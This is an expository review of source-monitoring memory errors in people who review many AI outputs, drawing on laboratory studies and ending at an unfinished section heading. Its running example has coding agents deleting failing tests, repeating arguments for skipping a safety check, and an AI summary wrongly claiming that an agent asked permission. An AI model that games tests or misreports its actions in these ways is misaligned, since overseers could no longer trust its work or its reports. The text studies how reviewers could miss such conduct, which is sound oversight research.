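# Source-monitoring errors in people who review large volumes of AI output

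## What is a source-monitoring error, and how could it arise in reviewing AI output?

A source-monitoring error is a mistake about where a memory came from. The person remembers the content, often quite accurately, but attributes it to the wrong speaker, document or occasion, or mistakes something imagined for something seen. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives examples ranging from telling a joke to the person who originally told it to you to mistaking a dream of childhood abuse for a memory of real abuse.

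Such errors could matter to people who check AI systems. A reviewer here is anyone who reads AI outputs to rate, approve, audit or report on them, and an output is a single answer, code change or transcript of an agent's run. A reviewer may go through dozens or hundreds of outputs and then have to say which one contained what. Many outputs look alike, and memory researchers have long known that people confuse similar sources, but hardly anyone has tested whether reviewers of AI output do so.

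### Content and source

Item memory is knowing that one has encountered content before, while source memory is knowing where, when or from whom it came. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) gives the example of someone who remembers a good dish but not the restaurant, and so cannot go back and order it. Source memory is harder than item memory, and poor attention during learning impairs it more.

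People can remember what they saw much better than where they saw it. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) describes a 1977 experiment in which college students saw photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later, the students had to pick the face they had seen from a pair and name the room. They chose the right face 96% of the time but the right room only 58% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

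The two kinds of memory are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Huang and Shanks mention an argument that most recognition tests are really source tests. Everyone in a word-memory experiment has met the word "pocket" thousands of times, so the test measures whether they remember it from this particular list. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a stock phrase familiar may have read it this morning or in any of the model outputs she has seen over the past year.

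### How people work out a source

The usual account of these errors is the source monitoring framework of Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), presented in *Source Monitoring*, a review article in *Psychological Bulletin*. Its central claim is that memories carry no label stating their origin, so people infer the origin from whatever they remember.

The inference depends first on what the person took in. A person registers some of an event's features and binds them together, linking a sentence to a voice, a place and a time of day, for example. Divided attention weakens this binding, as does focusing on one's own feelings instead of the details of the event.

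People later recall some of those features. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, sort them into context (where and when), sensory detail (colour, pitch), meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking. Someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures will probably think they heard it on the radio rather than saw it on television. Traces of thinking are especially useful for telling imagined events from perceived ones. Memories of imagined events tend to have less sensory detail and more traces of the effort of imagining them.

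The person then compares these features with what they expect memories from each source to be like. This is usually quick and automatic, but people tend to reason more slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences. In Johnson and Mitchell's example of slower reasoning, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. The quick judgement works fairly well because memories from different sources differ on average, but they overlap enough to cause errors. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. In this framework, the same process produces right and wrong attributions, so a wrong one may feel no different from a right one.

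Sometimes the features a person remembers fit every possible source equally well, leaving only familiarity, the sense of having met the content before. Huang and Shanks report Yonelinas's argument that familiarity cannot distinguish between two sources that are about equally familiar, such as a man and a woman who each read out half of a list. Researchers disagree about how much familiarity contributes in general. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel, in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, found that people often judged the source correctly with a feeling of just knowing, without recalling any detail, so vague and partial information can be enough. Huang and Shanks's own experiments also suggest this. They asked people to identify words that slowly became legible on a screen, and people were quicker to identify the words whose source they later judged correctly.

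People also judge where a memory came from by what seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that a statement must have appeared in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works as long as the world matches expectations, but it could mislead a reviewer. If she already thinks a certain model is careless, she would tend to attribute a half-remembered careless act to that model, and her report would then confirm what she believed before she started reading.

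Johnson and Mitchell list several conditions that make errors more likely: similar sources, divided attention at the time of the test, limited time for the judgement and lax standards for accepting an answer. *Children’s ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* adds repeated experience of the same kind of event and the passing of time, both of which bear directly on bulk reviewing.

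### Source amnesia

The term "source amnesia" is older than the source-monitoring framework. Evans and Thorn used it in a 1966 paper on hypnosis, and the observation behind it goes back at least to 1911, when Claparède described a patient with severe amnesia to whom he had read a story. A few minutes later she could recall details of it, but she flatly denied that anyone had read her a story and thought the details were ideas that had happened to cross her mind.

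Schacter and colleagues based an experiment on this observation. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table, and each gave participants half of a set of invented facts about people, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Because the facts were invented, a participant who later answered correctly must have learned the answer from one of the experimenters, barring a lucky guess. The test also included ordinary general-knowledge questions, so participants could plausibly say they had learned an answer at school or from a newspaper.

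This let the experimenters separate two mistakes that earlier work had treated as one. Schacter and colleagues called it source forgetting when a participant named the wrong experimenter, and source amnesia only when the participant claimed to be guessing or named a source outside the experiment.

Eight patients with severe memory disorders took the first version, in which each question was repeated after one or four others. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said she had read it in a newspaper article. Twenty-four university students took a longer version with 54 invented facts, and half of them took the test a week later. The table gives the results of Schacter and colleagues, and its lower three rows show the sources to which participants attributed the facts they recalled.

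| | Students, 20 minutes | Students, 1 week | Patients, seconds or minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 55% | 31% | 30% |
| Right experimenter | 85% | 58% | 37% |
| Wrong experimenter | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| Guess or outside source | 3% | 6% | 39% |

After a week, the students remembered about as few facts as the patients did. They hardly ever forgot that the facts came from the experiment, but they often forgot which experimenter the facts came from. The 58% figure overstates how well they remembered this, because a pure guess between two people is right half the time. When they named one of the two experimenters at all, they picked the right one in 64% of cases.

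This suggests that a reviewer with an ordinary memory is more likely to pick the wrong output from the batch than to forget the batch itself. It is only tentative evidence, because there were just twelve students at each delay, and they had two different people in front of them to tell apart, which gave them more help than a page of text usually does. Later writers use "source amnesia" more loosely than Schacter and colleagues did, for any case where someone remembers the content but cannot say where it came from, and this looser sense is more useful for reviewing.

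### Sixty transcripts

Suppose a reviewer spends a day reading 60 transcripts of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Half of the transcripts come from model A and half from model B, and she reads them in mixed order. Each transcript contains the agent's steps, stated reasoning and closing message, and the viewing software puts an AI-written summary at the top. She writes her report the next day.

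Nearly everything that would help her remember a source is missing. The transcripts share a font, a layout and a screen. Many of the tasks resemble each other, she has gone through the same kind of event sixty times, and a night has passed. If anything separates transcript 17 from transcript 41 in her memory, it is some odd detail, or what she happened to think while reading. Five things could go wrong:

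1. She writes that the agent in transcript 17, from model A, deleted a failing test. The deletion was in transcript 41, and model B did it. This is cross-output misattribution: blaming (or crediting) one output for something that another contained.
2. She remembers reading that an agent asked permission before it changed a database. The transcript contains no such request. The claim was in the AI summary, and she has taken it for something she saw in the transcript itself.
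3. Transcripts 8 and 52 are near-duplicates, with almost the same wording throughout. She does not notice, and passes one while failing the other.
4. Eleven transcripts justify skipping the same safety check. The argument is the same each time, in different words. She counts this recycled reasoning as eleven separate pieces of evidence that the check is unnecessary.
5. Several closing messages state that a certain software library fails under heavy load. No agent tested it. By evening the claim seems true to her, mainly because she has met it so often. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

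Strictly, only the wrong transcript and the misplaced summary are source-monitoring errors. Missing a near-duplicate is closer to a failure of item memory, since she does not recognise text she has already read. With the recycled argument, she could remember all eleven transcripts and still wrongly treat them as independent. Memory becomes part of the problem once she forgets which outputs the argument appeared in and can no longer see how much they share. In the library case, she feels a sense of familiarity but misinterprets what it indicates. It makes sense to study the five together because one afternoon of reading could produce them all, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

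Attributing a deletion to the wrong model also does more damage than attributing it to the wrong transcript from the same model. Suppose model A deleted tests in three transcripts and model B in five. If the reviewer remembers one of B's deletions as A's, she will count four each and miss the difference that the report was meant to find. If she instead remembers it as coming from another of B's transcripts, the comparison will still be right and only the reference will be wrong. She could search the transcripts before writing, but she will do that only if she thinks to doubt her memory.

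### Who reads this much, and what anyone has measured

Sixty responses is a realistic number to review. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) describes people who read tens to hundreds of responses to choose between models and prompts. That is far more than the one or two a chat window shows at a time, but fewer than the many thousands in a typical annotation study. Other people read responses to audit a model or to pick the best answer from a large set.

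Software maintainers are another group, and their load has grown quickly. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and that the number was still climbing on December 1. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human reading before submission. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time.

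Some of these changes were also similar. Lamb mentions a series of one-off patches from different authors to the same part of the program, each of which added a special case for some new query and opened up further bugs. Reviewers would probably find it hard to remember who submitted which change when similar ones arrive from different people over weeks. But Lamb reports no such mistakes, and complains instead about wasted attention and poor code. A queue of 500 doesn't mean that one reviewer has to remember 500 changes, and each pull request displays its number and its author's name. The DataFusion case is therefore evidence of high volume, but it doesn't establish whether reviewers confuse their sources.

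No published experiment appears to have measured source errors in people whose job is to oversee AI, although one study found that readers of AI outputs forget what they had concluded about a model. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) notes that little is known about source memory even for content that people create with an AI, which is a different activity from reviewing.

The closest parallel comes from a study of simulated police interviewing. Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024), in *Who Said What?*, asked 102 university students and staff to play a police interviewer and watch recordings of five witnesses to the same nightclub assault. The witnesses were all women of similar age, and the recordings lasted about eleven minutes in total. After a short break, the participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions, each about a detail that only one witness had given, and then said which witness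 it was, with photographs of all five in front of them. They got 77% to 83% of the details right, depending on the condition, but identified the correct witness 40% to 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

A more worrying finding for reviewers is that most wrong answers came with some sense of remembering or knowing. Participants labelled each answer as remembered, known or guessed, and they labelled fewer than half of their wrong attributions as guesses. Reviewers who feel they remember or know a source are unlikely to go back and check it.

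The volunteers watched passively and took no notes on what the witnesses said. A reviewer with a search box is better off, but she may have sixty sources rather than five, and no faces to help her tell them apart.

### Fatigue, over-trust and unrecognised AI text

A reviewer makes a source-monitoring error when she remembers something well but attributes it to the wrong source. For example, she may see a deleted test in transcript 41 and later remember the deletion as part of another transcript. Many review mistakes have other causes. A tired reviewer may skim transcript 41 without noticing the deletion, and then omit it from her report because she has no memory of it.

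Hanway and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to treat overload and source errors as separate problems. Half of the participants had to think up and write down follow-up questions while they watched. They scored about six percentage points lower than the others on the details and about three points lower on naming the witness, though the second difference was not statistically significant. This is slightly at odds with the view that inattention hurts source memory most, but with 51 people in each group, the experiment cannot exclude a drop of as much as eight points in naming the witness. Writing questions for eleven minutes also differs from reading transcripts for eight hours. It is safer to conclude that source memory was poor even without the extra work, so a rested reviewer with a lighter load might still confuse her sources.

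Over-trust in automation is also different from a source-monitoring error. Lamb notes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly because a coding agent has approved them. Such a maintainer may know exactly where the approval came from and still give it too much weight, a mistake that perfect source memory would not fix. But the two problems can combine. A reviewer who misremembers a claim from the AI summary as something she read in the transcript will give it as much trust as the transcript deserves, even if she distrusts AI summaries on principle.

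A rough test is to imagine asking her to reread the passage she cited. She should notice a pure source error as soon as she looks, because the deletion is not in transcript 17. Rereading would not correct over-trust, since she never thought the passage needed checking.

Recognising AI-written text is a separate problem from source monitoring, because the reader judges the text in front of them and doesn't need to remember an earlier occasion. *The AI Memory Gap* notes that people overrate their ability to identify where a text came from, especially when they think that AI writing has an obvious style. The reviewer in the 60-transcript example knows that AI wrote everything, but the same overconfidence could still mislead her if she cannot remember which model produced a passage and settles on model A because the passage sounds like it.

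## How can remembering a source be told apart from guessing it?

A reviewer who has to say which of two models wrote a passage will often be right by luck, so her number of correct answers is a poor measure of her memory. Psychologists have developed a way to separate memory from luck, mostly in laboratory experiments with words, pictures and invented speakers. In 2026, researchers in Mannheim used it to study how well members of the public remember which website they had read something on, when some of the sites were written by AI.

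### Why the share of correct answers misleads

The simplest score is the share of all previously seen items that a person assigns to the right source. Berres, Erdfelder and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Does sleep benefit source memory?*, argue that this score and its common variants all mix source memory with item memory and guessing. They think this is probably one reason studies of sleep and source memory have conflicting results.

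Suppose two reviewers have read passages from two models. One later recognises 90% of the passages and the other 60%. Both remember which model wrote half of the passages they recognise, and pick a model at random for the rest. If they call the passages they don't recognise new, they attribute 67.5% and 45% of all the passages to the right model, although they are equally good at remembering the source of what they recognise.

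Researchers often try to fix this by counting only the old passages that a person calls old. Both reviewers would then score 75% if they never guessed that a passage was old. But people do guess, and if each reviewer guesses "old" for half of the old passages she fails to recognise, the scores become 74% and 69%. The reviewer with the weaker item memory again seems to have the weaker source memory.

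Expectations can distort the score even more. If model A made three quarters of the mistakes in a batch, a reviewer who blamed A for every mistake would be right 75% of the time without remembering any of the sources.

Sometimes the count of correct answers even suggests the opposite of the true effect. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, showed 328 people statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", each followed by "true", "false" or a question mark. Participants later had to say which had followed each statement. An earlier study had found that for plausible statements, people identified "true" correctly more often than "false", with a weaker opposite trend for implausible ones. Ford and Nadarevic found this pattern again, although it was not significant in their preregistered analysis. This pattern seems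 to show that people remember a verdict better when it matches the statement's plausibility.

When Ford and Nadarevic separated memory from guessing, they found that people remembered a verdict better when it clashed with how plausible the statement was. People had nonetheless given more correct answers when the verdict fitted, because they guessed "true" more often for plausible statements and recognised statements better when the verdict fitted. Something similar could happen with a reviewer who expects model A to be careless. She might score best on A's lapses through guessing, but remember the source best when a model she trusted did something wrong.

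### The multinomial processing tree

A multinomial processing tree is a diagram of the ways a person could arrive at an answer in a memory test. At each fork, the person either remembers something or doesn't, or makes one guess rather than another, and each possibility has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the probability of that route, and adding the probabilities of all the routes that end in the same answer gives the expected frequency of that answer. Researchers then estimate the probabilities that best fit the answers people gave.

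Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, developed a family of such trees, with one measure for detecting that an item is old and another for identifying its source. Klauer and Wegener (1998), in *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, built a tree for an experiment from 1978 in which people read statements by speakers from two social groups and later have to say who said what. If they confuse speakers within a group more than speakers from different groups, they have presumably noticed the groups. But guessing also affects these errors, so Klauer and Wegener separated memory for the statement, the speaker and the speaker's group from three kinds of guessing. They checked in five experiments that the tree could measure these processes separately.

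This version suits reviewing well because transcripts can replace speakers and models can replace groups. A reviewer may have forgotten that the deleted test was in transcript 41 but still know that model B deleted it.

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, adapted the tree to websites. In their example, someone has read on ChatGPT's site that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. The test shows her the statement again and offers three AI-written sites, three human-written sites and the answer "new". She could reach an answer in these ways:

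1. She recognises the statement, with probability D, and remembers the site, with probability c. She answers ChatGPT.
2. She recognises the statement and has forgotten the site, but remembers that the site was AI-written, with probability d. She picks one of the three AI sites, so she has a one in three chance of being right.
3. She recognises the statement but remembers neither the site nor its type. She guesses "AI" with probability a and "human" otherwise, then picks one of the three sites of that type.
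4. She does not recognise the statement. With probability b she guesses that it is old, and then guesses a type and a site as before. Otherwise she answers "new".

The same steps apply to statements from human-written sites, with their own values of c and d. If the statement is new, she either detects this, again with probability D, or guesses.

The answer "Gemini" names the wrong site but the right type of site. She may have given it because she remembered getting the statement from an AI site, or she may not have recognised the statement and guessed twice. Researchers need the tree to separate these cases, and the new statements help. Nobody can remember the source of a statement they never saw, so any site that people name for a new statement must be a guess, and researchers can use these answers to learn how people guess.

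The tree simplifies by treating each kind of memory as all or nothing, whereas people often have a vague sense of a source. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared a tree of this kind with a model in which memory varies by degrees, across five experiments, and found the two equally valid as measuring tools.

Metzger and colleagues also used the same value of a whether or not people recognised the statement. People may guess differently in the two cases. Ülker and Bodemer (2026), in *Remembering others’ knowledge*, told 168 people how much a fictitious learning partner knew about each of 60 countries. When participants didn't recognise a country but guessed that they had seen it before, they overestimated how much partners described as experts knew about it and underestimated how much novices knew. They did not show this bias for countries they recognised.

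### Trivia from six websites

Metzger and colleagues recruited 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50 online and asked them to imagine researching for a pub quiz. Participants first read short descriptions of six websites. Based on a pilot study, the researchers had chosen three as AI-written and three as human-written, but they did not tell participants this. Participants then read 84 trivia statements, 42 from each type of site, each shown in a simplified screenshot of its website. After a filler task, they took a surprise test containing the same 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they either answered "new" or named the website.

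This experiment tested people as readers, whereas *The AI Memory Gap* concerned things people had created themselves, with or without AI. The table gives Metzger and colleagues' estimates.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a statement as old or new (D) | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Remembering the specific AI site (c) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Remembering the specific human site (c) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
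| Remembering that the site was AI-written (d) | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Remembering that the site was human-written (d) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Guessing "old" (b) | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Guessing "AI" (a) | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Participants remembered the statements well and almost nothing about where they had read them. For a statement from an AI site, the chance of naming the right site is

0.79 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.51/3) + 0.21 × 0.45 × 0.51/3 ≈ 0.157.

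The first part covers statements that participants recognised, and the second covers those they only guessed were old. The formula leaves out memory for the AI type because its estimate is zero. Participants would call about 88% of these statements old and name the right site for 17.7% of those, compared with 16.7% if they chose among six sites at random.

Even that 17.7% is nearly all lucky guessing. Participants would name the right site for six or seven of the 42 statements from AI sites, but they would remember the site for only about one in twenty of those correct answers, or roughly one statement for every three participants.

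They did slightly better with the human-written sites. By the same calculation, they would name the right site for about 22% of the statements they called old. Only memory for the human type was significantly above zero, but the standard errors are too large to conclude that people remember human authorship better than AI authorship.

Metzger and colleagues conclude that people do not spontaneously sort what they read online into AI-written and human-written. They caution that participants may never have paid attention to the sources, since nobody had told them to and their memory for the individual sites was just as poor. The researchers plan a follow-up with an American sample and more conspicuous sources.

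People can overlook a source. In the online experiment in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of participants who read a text labelled as AI-generated said afterwards that it had come with no source, and about 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. Some of the others may have read the label and forgotten it. A low value of c in the tree likewise doesn't show whether people overlooked the source or forgot it.

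The method Metzger and colleagues used would work for reviewers too, but their estimates don't predict how reviewers would do, because a reviewer's situation is different. She knows from the start that she will have to report which model did what, so she has a reason to notice the source. She also spends minutes on a transcript rather than seconds on a line of trivia. However, she has sixty similar transcripts to tell apart instead of six websites, and a longer delay before she reports. She also has to distinguish one model from another, rather than AI from human writers.

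A reviewer's instructions might also affect which sources she remembers. Becker, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions*, ran the "Who said what?" task with descriptions of how German and Turkish men had behaved. Participants whose instructions stressed individual behaviour remembered the men's ethnicity less well than those whose instructions mentioned ethnic groups. The difference was small, and only one of the two studies showed it clearly on its own. If this carries over to reviewing, someone told to look for dangerous actions might remember the actions but forget which model took them.

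### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

A reviewer could try to tell her own memories from guesses by trusting only the attributions she feels sure of. This would help somewhat, because people are on average more confident when they are right. But their confidence about a source also depends on how well they remember the content.

Sanders, Cowell and colleagues showed this with word lists in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance* (2022). In their second experiment, 34 students studied 120 words, each next to a picture of either a face or a landscape. The students then saw half of the words again in a recall exercise, without the pictures. This gave them more practice with those words but no new information about the pictures.

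The students recognised 93% of the practised words in the final test, compared with 75% of the others. They were no better at saying which picture had gone with a practised word, and if anything slightly worse. But practice made them more likely to give their answers about the picture the highest confidence rating. That share rose from 29% to 40% for wrong answers and from 55% to 59% for right ones. Combining these averages, about 73% of the most confident answers were right for practised words, compared with about 78% for the others, so the students' confidence was a little less reliable after practice.

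Sanders and colleagues propose that people accept weaker evidence about a source when they are sure they remember the item. Their results for words that the students had never studied, and which therefore had no correct picture to remember, support this. When students were certain that such a word was old, they also chose a picture with the highest confidence 48% of the time, compared with 11% when they were less certain.

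In the first experiment in the same paper, practice again raised the share of wrong answers that students gave with the highest confidence, from 34% to 40%, but it did not raise the share of right answers given with that confidence. Practice came first in this experiment and slightly harmed memory for the pictures, which may have cancelled out the gain in confidence for right answers.

The participants were students working with word lists, but reviewers often do something similar. A reviewer may copy a striking sentence into her notes without its transcript number and reread it several times before writing her report. Each time, she will remember the sentence better, and she may also become more confident that it came from transcript 17, with no new reason to think so.

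Expectations also mislead people about their own source memory. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* (Schaper and Bayen, 2025) reports experiments in which people predicted that they would remember the source better when an object was where they expected it, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. They actually remembered it equally well or better when the object was out of place, such as shampoo in a kitchen. Before some participants began, Schaper and Bayen played them a recording of about seven minutes that explained the mistake. This weakened the illusion but did not remove it.

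Ülker and Bodemer found a similar mismatch when they asked participants after the test how well they had done. Those with a novice partner thought they had remembered the partner's strong topics better than the weak ones, but they had remembered the weak ones better.

Such misjudgements affect what people choose to check. Schaper and Bayen cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred to restudy the unexpected pairs because they wrongly thought they would forget those sources. A reviewer might likewise recheck whether a model she considers careful deleted a test, but not recheck when the deletion fits her opinion of the model.

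### What a test of real reviewers would have to record

The test would need a log of every output a reviewer opened, showing which model wrote each one and the order in which she read them. The researchers could then show her passages that each appear in only one of those outputs, so that each passage has a single correct source. They would have to mix in new passages by the same models on similar tasks. A third of the statements in Metzger and colleagues' test were new.

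For each passage, the reviewer would say whether she had read it, which model wrote it, which transcript it came from and how sure she was. With two models and thirty transcripts from each, someone who remembers nothing will name the right model half the time by guessing, but the right transcript only once in sixty tries. Correcting for guessing therefore matters most for the answers about which model wrote the passage.

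The researchers should also ask the reviewer what she thinks of each model before she starts, and count how often each one misbehaves in the batch. They could then tell whether her guesses follow her expectations or the actual rates.

Researchers could check whether a reviewer noticed the source at all by having her enter the model's name when she opens a transcript. This adapts a method from Berres and colleagues, who had participants press a key to show where each picture was on the screen. Entering the name might itself improve her memory, so only half of the reviewers should do it.

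Ford and Nadarevic excluded 32 people from their laboratory study for taking notes, but notes and searches are part of a reviewer's job. Researchers studying reviewers should log both, test a reviewer's memory without them, and then check the attributions in the report she writes with them. A mistake in the memory test doesn't harm the report if she corrects it by searching.

Finding enough reviewers may be the hardest part. Ford and Nadarevic calculated that they needed 328 people to detect a difference of 0.10 in memory for the verdicts. Ülker and Bodemer needed 4,906 answers per comparison to detect a very small effect. With a team of ten, each member would need about 490 test passages to reach that number, or about 80 if the effect were two and a half times as large.

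With so few people, individual differences would also matter. Metzger and colleagues pooled the answers of all 101 participants. In a team of ten, pooling could hide one reviewer who constantly confuses her sources. Becker and colleagues used a version of the tree that estimates values for each person and allows for differences between test items. A study of reviewers would need a similar model, because some passages are far more memorable than others.

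## Do reviewers confuse their own thoughts, the output and an AI assistant's account of it?

A reviewer with sixty transcripts has to keep track of more than which of two models produced each one. She also forms her own thoughts as she reads, and she may use an AI assistant that summarises each transcript or points out its faults. When she writes her report, she has to know whether she saw something in the transcript, worked it out herself or read it in the assistant's account.

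The evidence on this comes from other users of AI, not working reviewers. People who write with a chatbot often forget which ideas were their own, and people who read a faulty AI summary of an event later answer questions about the event less accurately.

### Taking someone else's idea for one's own

Cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, is mistaking another person's idea for your own. Brown and Murphy published the first experiment on it in 1989, and The Marginalian (2014) quotes a description of their method. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of bird. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of new ones that nobody in the group had mentioned. The students plagiarised about 3% to 9% of the time, either by recalling someone else's example as their own or by offering an old example as new.

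*Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy found when people took turns with a "computer partner" in a word-search puzzle. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so the computer may not be the reason. The rate also depended on how long people waited before the test and how thoroughly they had processed the words. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* adds perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people try to remember to these factors. Much the same conditions cause other source errors, and a review of the research, *Claiming hidden memories as one’s own ideas* (2013), concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation.

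People also make the opposite mistake. When they try to recall a partner's answers, they often include some of their own, and these make up a larger share of what they recall than plagiarised answers do in the usual test. A wish to take credit is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. A reviewer might claim a flaw that her assistant found as her own discovery, or equally report her own suspicion as something the assistant flagged.

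### Forty ideas and a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues studied this kind of confusion with a chatbot in *The AI Memory Gap*. They gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas per problem, each in one to three keywords. Participants came up with the ideas themselves for half of the problems and used a chatbot for the other half. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

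Participants then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again switching between working alone and using the chatbot. When they used it, they could paste its text and delete parts but not type, so the wording was the chatbot's.

A little over six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, without the original keywords. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were about each answer. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work, so few could have prepared.

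The table gives the estimates in *The AI Memory Gap* of how often participants were right about the source.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

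The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model. The raw share of correct answers across all four combinations was 65.8% for ideas and 72.8% for sentences. The raw share for sentences is lower than any of the model's estimates for them, so the table may overstate how well people remembered who wrote the sentences.

Participants recognised about 87% of their old sentences, but they claimed to remember working on 27% of the new ones. The figure rose to 39% for new sentences about a problem they had worked on, even though each of these contained an invented name to make it stand out. This is a failure of item memory rather than source memory, but a reviewer whose transcripts all concern similar tasks could still make the same mistake and "remember" reading something that appeared in none of them.

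Participants were only slightly less confident when they did badly. Between the best and worst rows of the table, accuracy in attributing ideas fell by 55 percentage points, while confidence fell by only five points out of 100. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A reviewer in that position could not use her confidence to decide which attributions to check.

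At the end, participants also overestimated their overall scores, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Someone who got 60% right for ideas would therefore have estimated about 67%. This modest error is an average over all the items, including the new sentences. People misjudged themselves far more on the ideas they had taken from the chatbot and written up.

Zindulka and colleagues also used a multinomial processing tree to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When participants did not remember, they tended to claim the ideas and credit the chatbot with the wording, guessing "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a bare idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence seems like something a chatbot would write.

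The tree used a single set of values for all four combinations, so it does not show whether the chatbot weakened people's memory or changed the way they guessed.

Participants may also have got some answers right by judging the style of a sentence rather than remembering its source. In total, 58% said that style had helped them, including whether the spelling was British or American. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people in other studies recognise AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time. But those people usually judge text by strangers. Recognising your own style is easier, so style may have helped more here than that comparison suggests.

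### Why mixed work is worst

Participants did worst on ideas that came from the chatbot but that they had written up themselves. They correctly identified the source of 37.7% of these ideas, below the 50% expected from chance. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed "AI" at the average rate of 43% would have been right more often, so something besides forgetting must have led participants towards the wrong answer.

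Participants probably judged whose idea it was by who had written the sentence, since the sentence and the problem were all they had to go on. Someone who remembered writing the sentence could easily assume that the idea was hers too. This assumption is wrong only when the idea and the sentence have different sources. That matches the table, where both mixed rows are well below the other two. The tendency to claim ideas would explain why the two mixed rows differ, since claiming an idea is correct if it was the participant's and wrong if it was the chatbot's.

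Working on an idea can also make it feel like one's own. In both experiments in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people produced ideas and then either imagined or improved them. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. Improving ideas doubled the rate at which people claimed someone else's as their own. It made no difference whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's, so personal relevance alone does not explain the errors.

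This fits the source monitoring framework, because improving an idea leaves traces of thinking that people associate with their own ideas. Writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea probably leaves similar traces. If so, a reviewer who thinks hard about her AI assistant's suggestions could be more likely to mistake them for her own than one who copies them into her report without reading them.

### Which review work resembles this

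The participants in *The AI Memory Gap* were writing, not reviewing, but some review work involves a lot of writing. Someone who keeps the argument of a model's answer but rewords it is doing roughly what participants did in the worst row of the table. So is a reviewer whose assistant points out a flaw in transcript 17 and who then describes it in her own words. If she spots the flaw herself and has the assistant write the criticism, her task is closer to the row with 64.0%.

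Suppose the assistant suggests that an agent deleted a failing test on purpose, and the reviewer rewrites this for her notes. A week later, she remembers reaching the conclusion herself and tells a colleague that she and the assistant agree. The colleague now thinks both reached it independently, when only the assistant had. The reviewer would also underrate the assistant's contribution, so if the accusation turned out to be false, she would blame her own judgement and trust the assistant as much as before.

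Reviewers could find it harder to remember who wrote what in an edited answer than participants did in the experiment. Each sentence in the experiment came from either the participant or the chatbot, whereas an edited answer often mixes the two within a single sentence. But editing software usually keeps earlier versions, which a reviewer can look up.

The experiment is much less informative about reviewers who only score outputs, approve them or choose the better of two, because they write little or nothing that could mislead them. But they still draw conclusions as they read, and may later remember a conclusion as something they saw in the output.

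A survey question in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a hint of this confusion. People chatted with an AI about a policy, and some first saw a label saying that it was an AI. Afterward, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen the label. Of the 509 people in the control group, who hadn't, 150 (29.5%) said they had. Since 98% of this group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, many probably reasoned that there must have been a label. Some may only have been guessing, so the figure is not a clean measure of false memory. But a reviewer who knows that agents normally ask permission before changing a database could make the same kind of inference and "remember" that this one asked.

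### When the assistant's account is wrong

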